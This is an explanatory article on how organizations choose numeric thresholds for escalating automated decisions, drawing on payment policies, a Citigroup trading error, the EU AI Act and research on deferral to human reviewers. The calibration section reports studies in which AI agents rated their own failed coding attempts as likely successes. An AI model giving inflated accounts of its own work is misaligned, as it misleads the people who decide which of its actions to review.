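# How organizations choose numeric thresholds for escalating automated decisions

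## What an escalation threshold does

An escalation threshold is a number beyond which a decision goes to a reviewer or a stricter procedure instead of passing automatically. Organizations use these thresholds wherever they make more decisions than people can review. Accounts offices set them for payments, banks for trades, screening teams for risk scores, and legislators for the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Companies that use AI agents (software that takes actions such as purchases or code changes by itself) face the same choice. The threshold determines which mistakes someone has a chance to catch.

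Payments are the clearest example of an escalation threshold. Creighton University's *Accounting Policies* requires a second signature from the Business Office on a check for $10,000 or more, but not on one for $9,999.

In trading, the order system runs the same kind of test. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's British subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a stock index, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The system cancelled every order in the basket worth more than $2 billion or larger than 200 million shares. It also listed several hundred warnings, which the trader dismissed. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, and it lost $48 million.

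Legal thresholds work more slowly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). This figure is now under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, may argue against the classification.

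All of these thresholds have four parts: a measured quantity, a number, a reviewer, and a set of things the reviewer may do.

| Case | Measured quantity | Number | Reviewer | What the reviewer may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Amount | $10,000 | Business Office | Sign or refuse |
| Share order, warning | Value of one order | $50 million | The trader who entered it | Override the warnings or cancel everything |
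| Share order, block | Value of one order | $2 billion | Nobody | Nothing; the system cancels the order |
| AI model | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Apply the stricter rules or accept the developer's counter-arguments |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold by its first two parts, a quantity and the value it is compared with, with more scrutiny for whoever exceeds that value. The other two parts matter just as much, as the Citigroup order illustrates. Besides the limits on single orders, the system had a $100 million warning limit on the whole basket. The intended sale was $58 million and the mistaken one was $444 billion, more than four thousand times the limit, so any limit between those amounts would have distinguished them. The warning went off,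 although a missing data feed kept the basket's value out of the message. But the reviewer was the person who had made the mistake, and could dismiss the warning with a click.

### Missed cases and false alarms

A missed case is a wrong or harmful decision that was not escalated. A false alarm is an escalated case that needed no intervention. Moving the threshold to reduce one increases the other.

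Suppose an office pays 1,000 invoices a month, of which 20 are wrong. With a threshold of $10,000, 50 invoices go to the controller, including 4 of the wrong ones, so there are 46 false alarms and 16 missed cases. If the office lowers the threshold to $1,000, perhaps 400 invoices go to the controller, including 15 of the wrong ones, so there are 385 false alarms and 5 missed cases. The lower threshold catches 11 more errors but adds 339 unnecessary reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error and a review each cost. The office cannot reduce both false alarms and missed cases just by changing the threshold. To do that, it needs to measure something that separates wrong invoices from right ones better than the amount does, such as whether the vendor is new.

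Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the percentage from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. At 5% the control would presumably have halted many sound orders in those weeks. Nobody reviewed the setting again until after the May 2022 incident, in which the control suspended only 8 of the mistaken orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% limit would have suspended more of them and reduced the sales.

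An error can also get through after escalation if the reviewer approves it. The catch rate is the share of escalated wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. If the controller in the invoice example has a catch rate of 60%, the lower threshold stops 9 errors instead of 15. Escalating many sound decisions probably lowers the catch rate, because someone who reads more than 25 sound invoices for every wrong one may stop reading closely.

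### What the number applies to

An amount, such as the value of a check, is the easiest quantity to work with because the organization knows it exactly at the time of the decision and an auditor can confirm it later. But a larger amount does not always mean greater harm. Bommasani and colleagues observe more generally that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw discrete lines, and that thresholds favor whatever people can measure, even where the measurement captures only part of the risk.

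A score is an estimate, usually from a statistical model, of something like the probability that a payment is fraudulent. An organization can read a threshold on that score as a probability only if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the payments scored 0.9 turn out to be fraudulent. If the score is not calibrated, a threshold of 0.9 only marks a position in a ranking of payments.

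A cumulative threshold applies to the total of several actions. Western New Mexico University's *Accounts Payable Check Approval Policy* (2014) requires approval for invoices of $1,000 or more, and also for any check above $7,500, even if every invoice it pays is under $1,000. SMU's *Accounts Payable Policies* call for a contract or a purchase order once a vendor's invoices for the same service reach $5,000 in a year. Cumulative thresholds address splitting, in which someone divides a large action into several that each stay under a single-action limit. They also catch totals that grow large unintentionally. Citigroup's European system could block single orders but not a basket by its total value, and the FCA found that a block based on the basket's total value would have prevented the whole incident.

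Crossing a legal trigger changes the status of a company or product, not just the handling of one decision. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a US bank with $250 billion in assets, which becomes "systemically important" and comes under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. It also matters when the quantity can be measured. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns how a model performs on dangerous tasks only after building it, and how many people use it only after release. A law therefore cannot easily use either of those later measurements to impose duties on the training process.

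It also matters who does the measuring. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not. The AI Act also relies on developers to report their models, but according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk if it learns of one that no developer has reported.

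### Soft warnings and hard blocks

A user can dismiss a soft warning but not a hard block, which stops the action. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, the Citigroup order produced 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft warnings. All 711 appeared in one window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override every soft warning without scrolling down.

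Some thresholds do less than either of these two, and others fall between them. Citigroup's execution system sent its monitoring staff an information alert for each incoming order above $25 million, without stopping the order. It could also suspend an order until a monitoring desk released it, so that someone other than the trader made the decision. This is arguably the most useful arrangement for a serious error, provided the desk is paying attention. On that morning the usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate the alerts.

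A false alarm does more harm when the block is stronger, because a hard block stops a legitimate large trade while a warning only delays it by a few seconds. So organizations tend to set hard blocks much higher than soft ones. At Citigroup the hard limit on a single order was $2 billion, 40 times the soft limit of $50 million. Between the two limits, the main protection was a warning that traders could dismiss, and most of the mistaken basket fell in that range. The hard blocks stopped 58 of the 349 orders, and the other 291, with a combined value of $196 billion, went on to the next system. Three days after the incident, Citigroup cut the hard limit to $250 million.

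### Why organizations use a number instead of judgment

Legal scholars discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. A rule is specified in advance, such as requiring a second signature on checks of $10,000 or more. If the requirement instead covers "unusual payments", it is a standard, and whoever applies it must decide which payments are unusual. Rules make decisions more uniform, more predictable and easier to make, but they are rigid and their results can look arbitrary. Coenen (2014) calls these tradeoffs familiar in a discussion of how the US Supreme Court frames its doctrines.

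Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content beforehand, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. An organization writes a rule once and applies it every time, so a rule makes more sense when there are many decisions. Automation strengthens the case for rules, since software cannot act on a word like "unusual" until someone defines it as a measurable quantity with a numeric limit. Kaplow also argues that people follow a rule more closely when they can easily work out in advance what it requires. A clerk who knows an escalation threshold can tell when to ask for a signature, but can also find ways to avoid asking.

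The Citigroup case combines the two forms and shows that a firm working under a standard bears the risk of choosing the wrong number. British market rules require trading firms' controls to be effective and suitable to the business. Citigroup had to translate that standard into dollar limits. It learned only later, from a decision fining it £27.8 million for this and other failings, that the FCA considered $2 billion per order too high.

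In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) regards the arguments for rules from certainty and predictability as often overstated, and treats rules largely as devices for allocating power. Escalation thresholds fit that description well. The signature schedule at Upper Iowa University allocates the power to commit the university by letting a budget officer alone approve up to $5,000, bringing in the president or chief financial officer above that, and requiring the board of trustees for anything over $100,000. The schedule also provides accountability, because if a $60,000 payment turns out badly, there is no dispute about whose signatures it needed.

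Organizations that use a numeric threshold give up some fit to the individual case. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it catches conduct it was not meant to catch, and underinclusive when it misses conduct it was meant to catch. For an escalation threshold, these errors are false alarms and missed cases. A $10,000 limit stops a routine $12,000 rent payment and passes a fraudulent $3,000 invoice. An escalation threshold sacrifices less fit than an ordinary rule, however, because it determines only whether a person reviews the case. The reviewer can use judgment and approve the rent payment, which then goes out a day late. No one applies judgment to cases that are not escalated, so missed cases cause most of the lasting damage from a poorly fitting threshold.

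Some thresholds can be corrected in both directions. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, recommends accepting a legitimate kind of rule revision in which officials and citizens may soften a rule's hard edges. Schauer describes legal systems in which rules have presumptive but not conclusive force. The AI Act's compute threshold works roughly this way, since the developer may contest the presumption it creates and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models that the threshold misses.

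### Where the numbers come from

An organization can calculate its threshold. Roughly, it escalates a decision when the expected loss from letting it through unreviewed exceeds the cost of reviewing it. The calculation requires estimates of how often the system makes errors, how much those errors lose, and how often reviewers catch them, which may not exist for a new system.

Reviewer capacity is easier to observe. If five analysts can each read 40 flagged cases a day, the team sets the score at whatever level produces 200 cases a day. This keeps the queue from growing, but the threshold then rises when business picks up and falls when the team hires, even though the harm from a missed case hasn't changed. The European Commission's explanation of its 10^25 FLOP threshold uses somewhat similar backward reasoning, though the aim was coverage, not workload. The threshold is meant to capture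 the most advanced models, which a handful of companies develop.

Copying an existing threshold is even quicker. Eleven days after the 2022 incident, Citigroup gave its European system a hard block on baskets above $4 billion, the same figure its New York desk used. A copied number is easy to defend to an auditor, but the organization also adopts the reasoning behind the original, good or bad, and applies it to a different business. The $4 billion block would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it would still let through one almost 70 times the size of the basket the trader meant to sell.

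Other thresholds come from negotiation. Department heads want to spend without asking, finance offices want to review more of the spending, and they settle on a limit both can accept. Legislators bargain in much the same way, but with more parties. A threshold set this way may reflect bargaining power more than risk.

Organizations also set thresholds by convention, especially by choosing round figures. The university limits above are $1,000, $5,000, $7,500, $10,000 and $100,000, and the AI Act uses a power of ten. A cost calculation would rarely produce such values. Round thresholds suggest that nobody calculated the second digit, but they don't prove carelessness, since staff remember round numbers and the underlying estimate may be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

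In practice these origins mix, and the people who run a threshold may no longer know how it was chosen. They can test this by asking what would make the number change. A calculated threshold should change when losses or error rates change, and a capacity-based one should change when the team grows. A conventional one may stay the same until something goes wrong.

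## Calculating a threshold from the costs of error and review

An organization can calculate a threshold by comparing the cost of one decision with and without a review. Let p be the chance that the automated decision is wrong, and L the loss if it is. If the decision passes automatically, the organization loses p × L on average. If the decision goes to a reviewer, the organization pays c for the review and still loses p × (1 − q) × L on average, where q is the catch rate, because the reviewer misses some errors. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

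p × q × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. An accounts office that knows the amount of each payment but not its risk should escalate amounts above c / (p × q). A screening team whose cases all involve similar losses should escalate those whose chance of error exceeds c / (q × L). If both the chance of error and the loss vary, the organization has to compare their product. A 1% risk of losing $50,000 justifies a review more than a 20% risk of losing $1,000, because the expected losses are $500 and $200.

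The rule assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they sometimes do, c must also include the average cost of those mistakes.

### A refund agent

Suppose a company's AI agent issues refunds and gets 2% of them wrong. A wrong refund loses the whole amount, a review costs $6, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. The threshold is $6 / (0.02 × 0.8) = $375. Reviewers catch one error per 62.5 reviews on average, and those reviews cost $375, so reviewing smaller refunds costs more than it saves.

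| Error rate | Catch rate | Threshold | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | $375 | 62.5 |
| 0.5% | 80% | $1,500 | 250 |
| 0.5% | 40% | $3,000 | 500 |

When the agent improves to a 0.5% error rate, the threshold rises to $1,500. Reviewers now see one wrong refund in 200 instead of one in 50. If seeing fewer errors lowers their catch rate to 40%, the threshold doubles to $3,000.

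A lower catch rate justifies less review, because nobody should pay $6 for a review that prevents $4 of losses. But it is also a reason to improve review, which the calculation leaves out because it takes the catch rate as given. On a $6,000 refund, the expected loss without review is $30. Including the $6 review, the company's total cost is $12 with an 80% catch rate and $24 with a 40% catch rate. Raising the threshold doesn't reduce that $12 difference, because a $6,000 refund goes to review either way. If the catch rate has fallen to 40%, the company would do better to pay $12 for a more careful review that catches 80%, which would bring the total down to $18.

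Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, simulated error-prone reviewers for a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. Their policy cost the equivalent of 0.567 reviews a day with perfect reviewers and 1.994 with reviewers who were right 70% of the time. Adjusting the policy to the reviewers' accuracy cut escalations from 44.0% of days to 36.8% and lowered the cost to 1.563, eliminating only about 30% of the increase.

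These simulated reviewers could also overturn correct predictions, so review improves accuracy only if they are right more often than the model on the escalated cases, here more than about 93% of the time. Reviewers with 90% accuracy reduced the whole system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%.

### Where the rule comes from

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters and could decline to identify damaged ones. He considered both minimizing expected loss, given weights for the consequences of each outcome, and minimizing errors at a fixed rejection rate. Organizations pursue the first aim when they set thresholds by cost and the second when they set them by reviewer capacity.

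Engineers call this choice a reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule in the form Chow gave it in 1970. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c. At c = 0.2, it answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the case. Chow's rule is the inequality above with L = 1 and a perfect reviewer.

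Medicine has a similar rule. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked when a doctor should treat a patient who may have a disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write in *The threshold model revisited* that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Pauker and Kassirer also consider cases where a further test is available. The test corresponds to the reviewer and has its own risks and errors. They derive two thresholds for these cases, and the doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between.

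Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general version for machine learning and let the loss vary with the case. In his credit card example, a bank earns 2% on a legitimate purchase it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing an honest customer costs it $20, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, but a $1,000 purchase once it passes about 4%, so it can be rational to refuse a large purchase that is very probably legitimate.

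Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If the refund company counted a blocked $500 error as $500 gained and a missed one as $500 lost, it would double L and set its threshold at half the right level.

### Calibration

Before using a confidence score in this rule, an organization needs to check that the score is calibrated. An analyst takes past decisions with known outcomes, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with the share that were right. A reliability diagram plots this comparison. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. If 600 answers average 0.95 confidence and 90% are right, and another 400 average 0.70 and 75% are right, the error is 0.05.

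That average hides the fact that one group is over-confident and the other under-confident. It also gives weight to scores that don't matter for the decision. With a threshold of 0.8, an organization handles cases scored 0.88 and 0.96 the same way, so it mostly needs the score to be accurate around the threshold.

Miscalibrated confidence scores can be expensive. If a $6 review catches 80% of errors on $500 refunds, the company should escalate when the chance of error exceeds 1.5%, or when confidence falls below 98.5%. But if refunds scored at 98.5% are right only 90% of the time, the company is skipping $6 reviews that would each prevent an average of $40 in losses.

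*Beveridge* (2026), which presents a family of AI models built for routine decisions, contains an example of each kind of failure. On customer-support questions, a subject outside its training, one model gave 98.8% of its answers a confidence above 0.8, and 88.3% of those were correct. A threshold of 0.8 would have sent almost nothing to review, and more than one in nine of the accepted answers would have been wrong. Another model, on a different test, put only 14.0% of its answers above 0.8, although 97.1% of those were correct, so the same threshold would have sent most of its answers to people for review. General-purpose language models gave the maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers, and no threshold can separate answers with equal scores.

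AI agents have been over-confident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), researchers asked agents to estimate how likely it was that attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks had succeeded. The estimates averaged 73% for agents based on GPT models, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, compared with actual success rates of 35%, 22% and 27% respectively. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, so a threshold of 70% would have let most of the failures through without review. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to check on its own tasks. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), four language models were under-confident when recommending films and over-confident when recommending toys, which suggests that a threshold tuned on one product line may fail on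 another.

A poorly calibrated score can still be useful if it ranks cases correctly. For such classifiers, Elkan advises finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability. The resulting number may look odd. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a threshold of 0.53 produced automated answers that were 95% accurate and covered 62% of the workload. But 95% is the average accuracy of all answers above the threshold, and the cost rule applies to each answer separately. If the score is calibrated, answers just above 0.53 are wrong almost half the time. A company that sets its threshold by average accuracy may therefore automate many cases it should review.

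It also seems wise to keep the costs of error out of the probability estimate. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports a test of four AI code reviewers, which gave probabilities both when all errors were equally costly and when one kind was ten times as costly. When the researchers applied the high-cost threshold, all four did worse with the probabilities given under the high cost than with those given under equal costs. If a model has already shifted its estimate towards caution, applying the threshold counts the same cost twice.

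### Two thresholds

Many systems answer yes or no, so high and low scores can both be safe to automate. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) study a policy that automatically answers "no" below a lower threshold and "yes" above an upper one, and sends the cases between them to a person. If the aim is only to get the most answers right, the best cases to review are those with scores nearest 0.5, where the automatic answer is wrong about half the time.

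Unequal costs make this band asymmetrical. Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a dangerously warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and that a false warning costs as much as three. If the reviewer is perfect, a prediction of "safe" should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "dangerous" when that chance exceeds 33.3%. The review band therefore runs from a 1% to a 67% probability of danger.

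Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases for each of 900 pairs of thresholds, repeating each simulation 100 times. They assumed that scores were calibrated and reviewers made no mistakes. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases found. A perfect system has an F1 of 1. With scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, they could reach an F1 of about 0.93 at best by reviewing 20% of cases. Reviewing more cases raised F1 further, but by less and less. Good results took only a little review when most scores were near 1, but much more when most were near 0.

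They then applied the method to their own system for matching database records and got an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. They had no correct labels for these records, so they computed F1 from the system's own scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. This makes the result weaker evidence than it sounds, because an over-confident system would also get a high F1 this way.

### Learning to defer

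A single catch rate is a simplification, because reviewers are better at some cases than others. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) used samples of an expert's past decisions to train a classifier together with a second function that decides whether to hand each case to the expert. When only accuracy counts, the best policy is to defer a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to get it right. If deferring has a constant cost instead, their formula reduces to Chow's.

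Training the classifier together with the rule that sends cases to the expert lets the classifier specialize. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, one of which the expert judges perfectly. A simple classifier trained on everyone may do badly on both groups. If it is trained together with the rule, the expert can take the first group and the classifier can be fitted to the second.

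Later work accounts for changes in the expert's performance over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system sends fewer cases to an expert who is probably tired. On an image-labeling task with simulated experts, it raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed real annotators' answers, though the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement. Most of the benefit came from learning the expert's usual pattern over a session, so a company might get much of it from a schedule based on that pattern.

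More elaborate methods don't always lower costs, though. On the river data, two learned deferral rules cost 1.048 and 1.310 a day, while Chow's rule, applied to the model's plain confidence, cost 0.416. Yu and colleagues had adapted the learned rules to a fixed classifier, which removes the benefit of joint training. Their own risk estimator ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did but still cost more, at 0.567. It relied on 1,195 examples to identify a 1% risk, which is very few for so rare an event. For an organization with a well-calibrated model and limited data, a simple confidence threshold is probably the better starting point.

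### When reviewers are scarce

The rule so far assumes that the organization can buy as many reviews as it wants at price c, but in the short term it often can't. It should then review the cases with the largest expected savings until the reviewers run out of time. This has the same effect as raising the price of a review, and economists call the increase a shadow price. Suppose the rule gives the refund company a threshold of $1,500, but its reviewers only have time for refunds above $2,500. At a 0.5% error rate and an 80% catch rate, reviewing a $2,500 refund prevents an expected $10 of losses. The effective price of a review is therefore $10, made up of the normal $6 price and a $4 shadow price. The company would gain that $4 from one more review at the normal price, so a higher shadow price makes a stronger case for hiring reviewers.

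A screening team that reads the 200 highest-scoring cases a day follows this policy only if the cases involve similar losses. Otherwise it should rank them by expected savings.

The shadow price changes with the backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a queue in which each escalated case delays the ones behind it. The cost of escalating is then the cost of the review plus the expected cost of that delay, and the system compares this sum with the expected loss from a wrong answer. When the queue is full, the system has to accept every answer, however doubtful. In the model, an organization that estimates error rates as it goes can get stuck with a wrong estimate, because it learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If it overestimates accuracy on one kind of case, it stops escalating that kind and gets no reviews that could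 correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy until it has enough reviews.

A shortage of reviewers can also mean that no acceptable threshold exists. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a procedure in which an organization caps the share of documents it can review and counts the losses that remain after review, including those from reviewers' mistakes. The organization chooses the threshold using one set of documents and tests it on another. If no threshold satisfies all the limits, the system is not allowed to process documents on its own. The procedure also bars anyone from loosening the threshold after seeing the test errors.

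### When losses are hard to estimate

Refunds suit this method unusually well because the loss is the refund amount, which is already known. In many other settings L is a guess, and an error in L makes the threshold wrong too. If L is actually ten times larger than estimated, the right threshold on the probability of error is ten times lower.

When the loss from an error is uncertain, an organization can calculate the result for a range of losses. Yu and colleagues varied the cost of a missed warm day from 1 to 500 reviews. At a cost of 5, their policy was slightly more expensive than full automation (0.275 against 0.268 a day), at 10 it was 19% cheaper, and at 100 it was 78% cheaper. Someone who is sure that a miss costs at least 10 reviews can therefore choose this policy over full automation without knowing the exact figure. For the same purpose, *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026)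 uses curves that show the avoidable expense at every ratio of review cost to loss.

This works less well for heavy-tailed losses, where a few errors account for most of the damage. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 errors cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $1 million. The average loss is about $1,100. But a company that has seen 50 errors has a 95% chance of having seen only $100 errors, so it will probably estimate L at $100. With a $6 review and an 80% catch rate, it would escalate cases with more than a 7.5% chance of error, when the threshold should be about 0.7%. Its records would not reveal the mistake, and using a range of losses based on them probably wouldn't either.

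Irreversible losses raise a different difficulty, because the rule relies on averages and some losses prevent an organization from making any more decisions. Suppose a company worth $50 million makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of bankrupting it. The expected loss per decision is $50, so the rule rejects a review that costs $60 even if it catches every error. Without review, though, the company has almost a 10% chance of going bankrupt within the year. An investor with many such companies might accept that risk, but the employees probably wouldn't. A hard limit on the worst outcome seems more sensible here than a larger value for L.

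Errors may also share a cause. Suppose a software fault makes the refund agent wrongly pay 2,000 refunds of $300 in one afternoon. Each is below the $375 threshold, but together they lose $600,000. The rule still gives the correct average loss, because expected losses add up whether or not errors are correlated, but it undervalues review. Under the rule, reviewing one $300 refund is worth $4.80, yet a single review early that afternoon might have exposed the fault and stopped the remaining refunds. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to use cumulative thresholds and to review some small cases at random. They also weaken review by a second AI system. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* lists false consensus from correlated failures among the sources of uncertainty in groups of agents. If the reviewing model shares the first model's blind spots, its catch rate on those errors may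 be close to zero, even if it is high on others.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is novel. The cost rule handles ambiguity, but when a case is unlike anything in the data, the estimate of p may be meaningless. When Yu and colleagues moved their model to ten other river stations, it was wrong between 34% and 83% of the time. A separate check on whether the inputs resembled the training data flagged every day at every station. At eight of the ten, the lowest-cost policy was to send everything to a perfect reviewer, which is a sensible fallback but means automating nothing.

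### Reading the costs back from a threshold

A threshold chosen by judgment, without these estimates, still implies a ratio between the cost of a review and the loss from an error. A doctor who treats at a 10% probability of disease acts as if the benefit were nine times the harm. Creighton University requires a second signature at $10,000. If a signature costs $10 of staff time, that threshold makes sense when the second signer catches one error in every 1,000 checks of about that size. An office that finds the signer catching one in 100 should lower the threshold to about $1,000. This calculation needs only the share of reviews that correct an error, which is p × q, so the office doesn't have to estimate p and q separately.

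The reply is strongest for thresholds like this one, where the losses are ordinary and the reviews leave a record. It is weaker when a staffing limit determined the threshold, because the implied cost then includes a shadow price that nobody chose. A second signature may also deter fraud or establish who is responsible, and a calculation based on caught errors omits both benefits.

Inferring a doctor's values from a treatment threshold also depends on using the right model. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not widely used the treatment-threshold formula, partly because its results seemed implausibly far from actual practice. One explanation for the gap is that doctors feel regret and don't simply maximize expected benefit. Another is that people have applied the formula to the wrong problems. With recurrent blood clots, for example, recurrence is both the disease and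 the harm that treatment should prevent, so the formula counts it twice. The correct threshold is the same as or lower than the one the original formula gives, and anyone who used that formula to infer a doctor's values would get them wrong.

A threshold on an uncalibrated score does not reveal the implied ratio between the costs of error and review, because the score does not give a probability. Where rare disasters dominate the losses, the ratio can be computed but is hard to challenge, because a defender of almost any threshold can assume a worst case that justifies it. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has both problems. Training compute is neither a loss nor a probability, so calculating the implied costs would first require estimating how likely a model just above the threshold is to cause serious harm, and how much of that harm the Commission's scrutiny would prevent.

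## Spending limits and approval matrices

Most organizations set out their spending thresholds in an approval matrix, also called a delegation-of-authority matrix. The rows list types of spending, such as equipment, travel and consulting, and the columns list roles, from a department's budget officer up to the board. Each cell gives the largest amount that role may commit alone. A purchase moves up the roles until it reaches one whose limit covers it.

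An approval matrix needs separate rows for different types of spending because the same amount can carry different risks. An office might let a manager approve $20,000 of laptops but only $2,000 of consulting, because the price and delivery of a laptop are easier to check. Under the cost rule, consulting should have a lower threshold because the chance of error is higher.

The US government publishes a row of this kind for contracts that an agency wants to award without full competition. The agency must justify this in writing, and the contract's value determines who approves the justification. The dollar thresholds took effect on 1 October 2025, under a final rule in the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), the rulebook for federal purchasing.

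| Value of the contract | Who approves the justification |
|---|---|
| Up to $900,000 | The contracting officer making the purchase |
| Up to $20 million | An official responsible for promoting competition |
| Up to $90 million ($150 million for the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard) | The head of the purchasing organization |
| Above that | The agency's senior procurement executive |

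The limit is higher for three agencies that buy ships, aircraft and rockets, probably because their reviewers have limited time. A $90 million limit would give their top procurement officials many more justifications to read.

A matrix must also specify which amount its limits apply to. A three-year lease at $4,000 a month stays under a $5,000 limit on each payment, but it commits the organization to $144,000. Many organizations therefore apply the limit to the whole contract, or add a cumulative limit, as SMU does.

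Whether an invoice is paid automatically depends on its paperwork as well as its amount. Once someone has approved a purchase order, an accounts system can pay the invoice without further approval if it matches the order and a record of delivery. An $80,000 invoice may therefore be paid automatically while a $300 invoice with no order needs a signature. The system usually tolerates a small mismatch, perhaps 2% of the price, and this tolerance is another escalation threshold.

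### Few contracts, most of the money

Thresholds on amounts are attractive because a few large transactions usually account for most of the spending. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) gives the sizes of about 376,000 US federal contracts from fiscal year 2016, excluding research contracts, standing agreements and purchases under $5,000. The table shows what would go to review at different thresholds.

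| Review contracts above | Number reviewed | Share of contracts | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 125,700 | 33.4% | 98.2% |
| $50,000 | 74,800 | 19.9% | 97.0% |
| $300,000 | 17,600 | 4.7% | 93.1% |
| $1 million | 7,700 | 2.0% | 89.7% |
| $5 million | 2,300 | 0.6% | 81.8% |

With a $300,000 threshold, reviewers would read fewer than one contract in twenty and still cover 93% of the spending. Lowering the threshold to $50,000 would add 57,200 reviews but cover only another 3.9% of the spending.

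A threshold that covers most of the spending can still miss many of the errors. The contracts below $300,000 total $10.9 billion, so if suppliers overcharged by 10% on all of them, the government would lose $1.1 billion without a single review. Large contracts also tend to attract attention even without a threshold, and waste may be more common among small ones.

### The US federal thresholds

Two thresholds govern most federal purchasing. In October 2025, the micro-purchase threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000, and the simplified acquisition threshold rose from $250,000 to $350,000.

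Up to the micro-purchase threshold, an employee can buy without collecting competing quotes, often with a government credit card. These purchases are also exempt from the Buy American Act, according to *Procurement Reform*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Between that threshold and $350,000, a contracting officer can work from informal quotes and has broad discretion. Above $350,000, the officer normally has to write an evaluation plan, have a team score the proposals, and negotiate with the best-rated bidders. Losing bidders above this level can file formal protests. The largest exception lets agencies buy many commercial products under simplified procedures up to $9 million.

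A 2004 law requires most federal purchasing thresholds to be adjusted for consumer prices every five years and then rounded. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2005), amounts between $10,000 and $100,000 are rounded to the nearest $5,000, and amounts between $100,000 and $1 million to the nearest $50,000. Rounding had a large effect in 2025. Congress had set the previous amounts in the defense act for fiscal year 2018, as Roger Waldron of the Coalition for Government Procurement explained at the time. Prices then rose by about 30%, which would have raised the $10,000 threshold to roughly $13,000 and the $250,000 threshold to roughly $325,000. Rounding brought them to $15,000 and $350,000, increases of 50% and 40%.

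The figure of $325,000 is halfway between $300,000 and $350,000. The FAR Council used the April 2025 price index instead of the March index it had used previously. The two indexes differed by only 0.3%, but the choice may have decided whether the threshold rose by $50,000 or $100,000.

The council said it aimed to maintain the status quo. In recent years, agencies made about 49,000 awards a year between the old and new micro-purchase thresholds, and about 5,150 between the old and new simplified acquisition thresholds. Adjusting the thresholds for inflation keeps these awards from becoming subject to stricter procedures as prices rise, but it also preserves any mistake in the original number.

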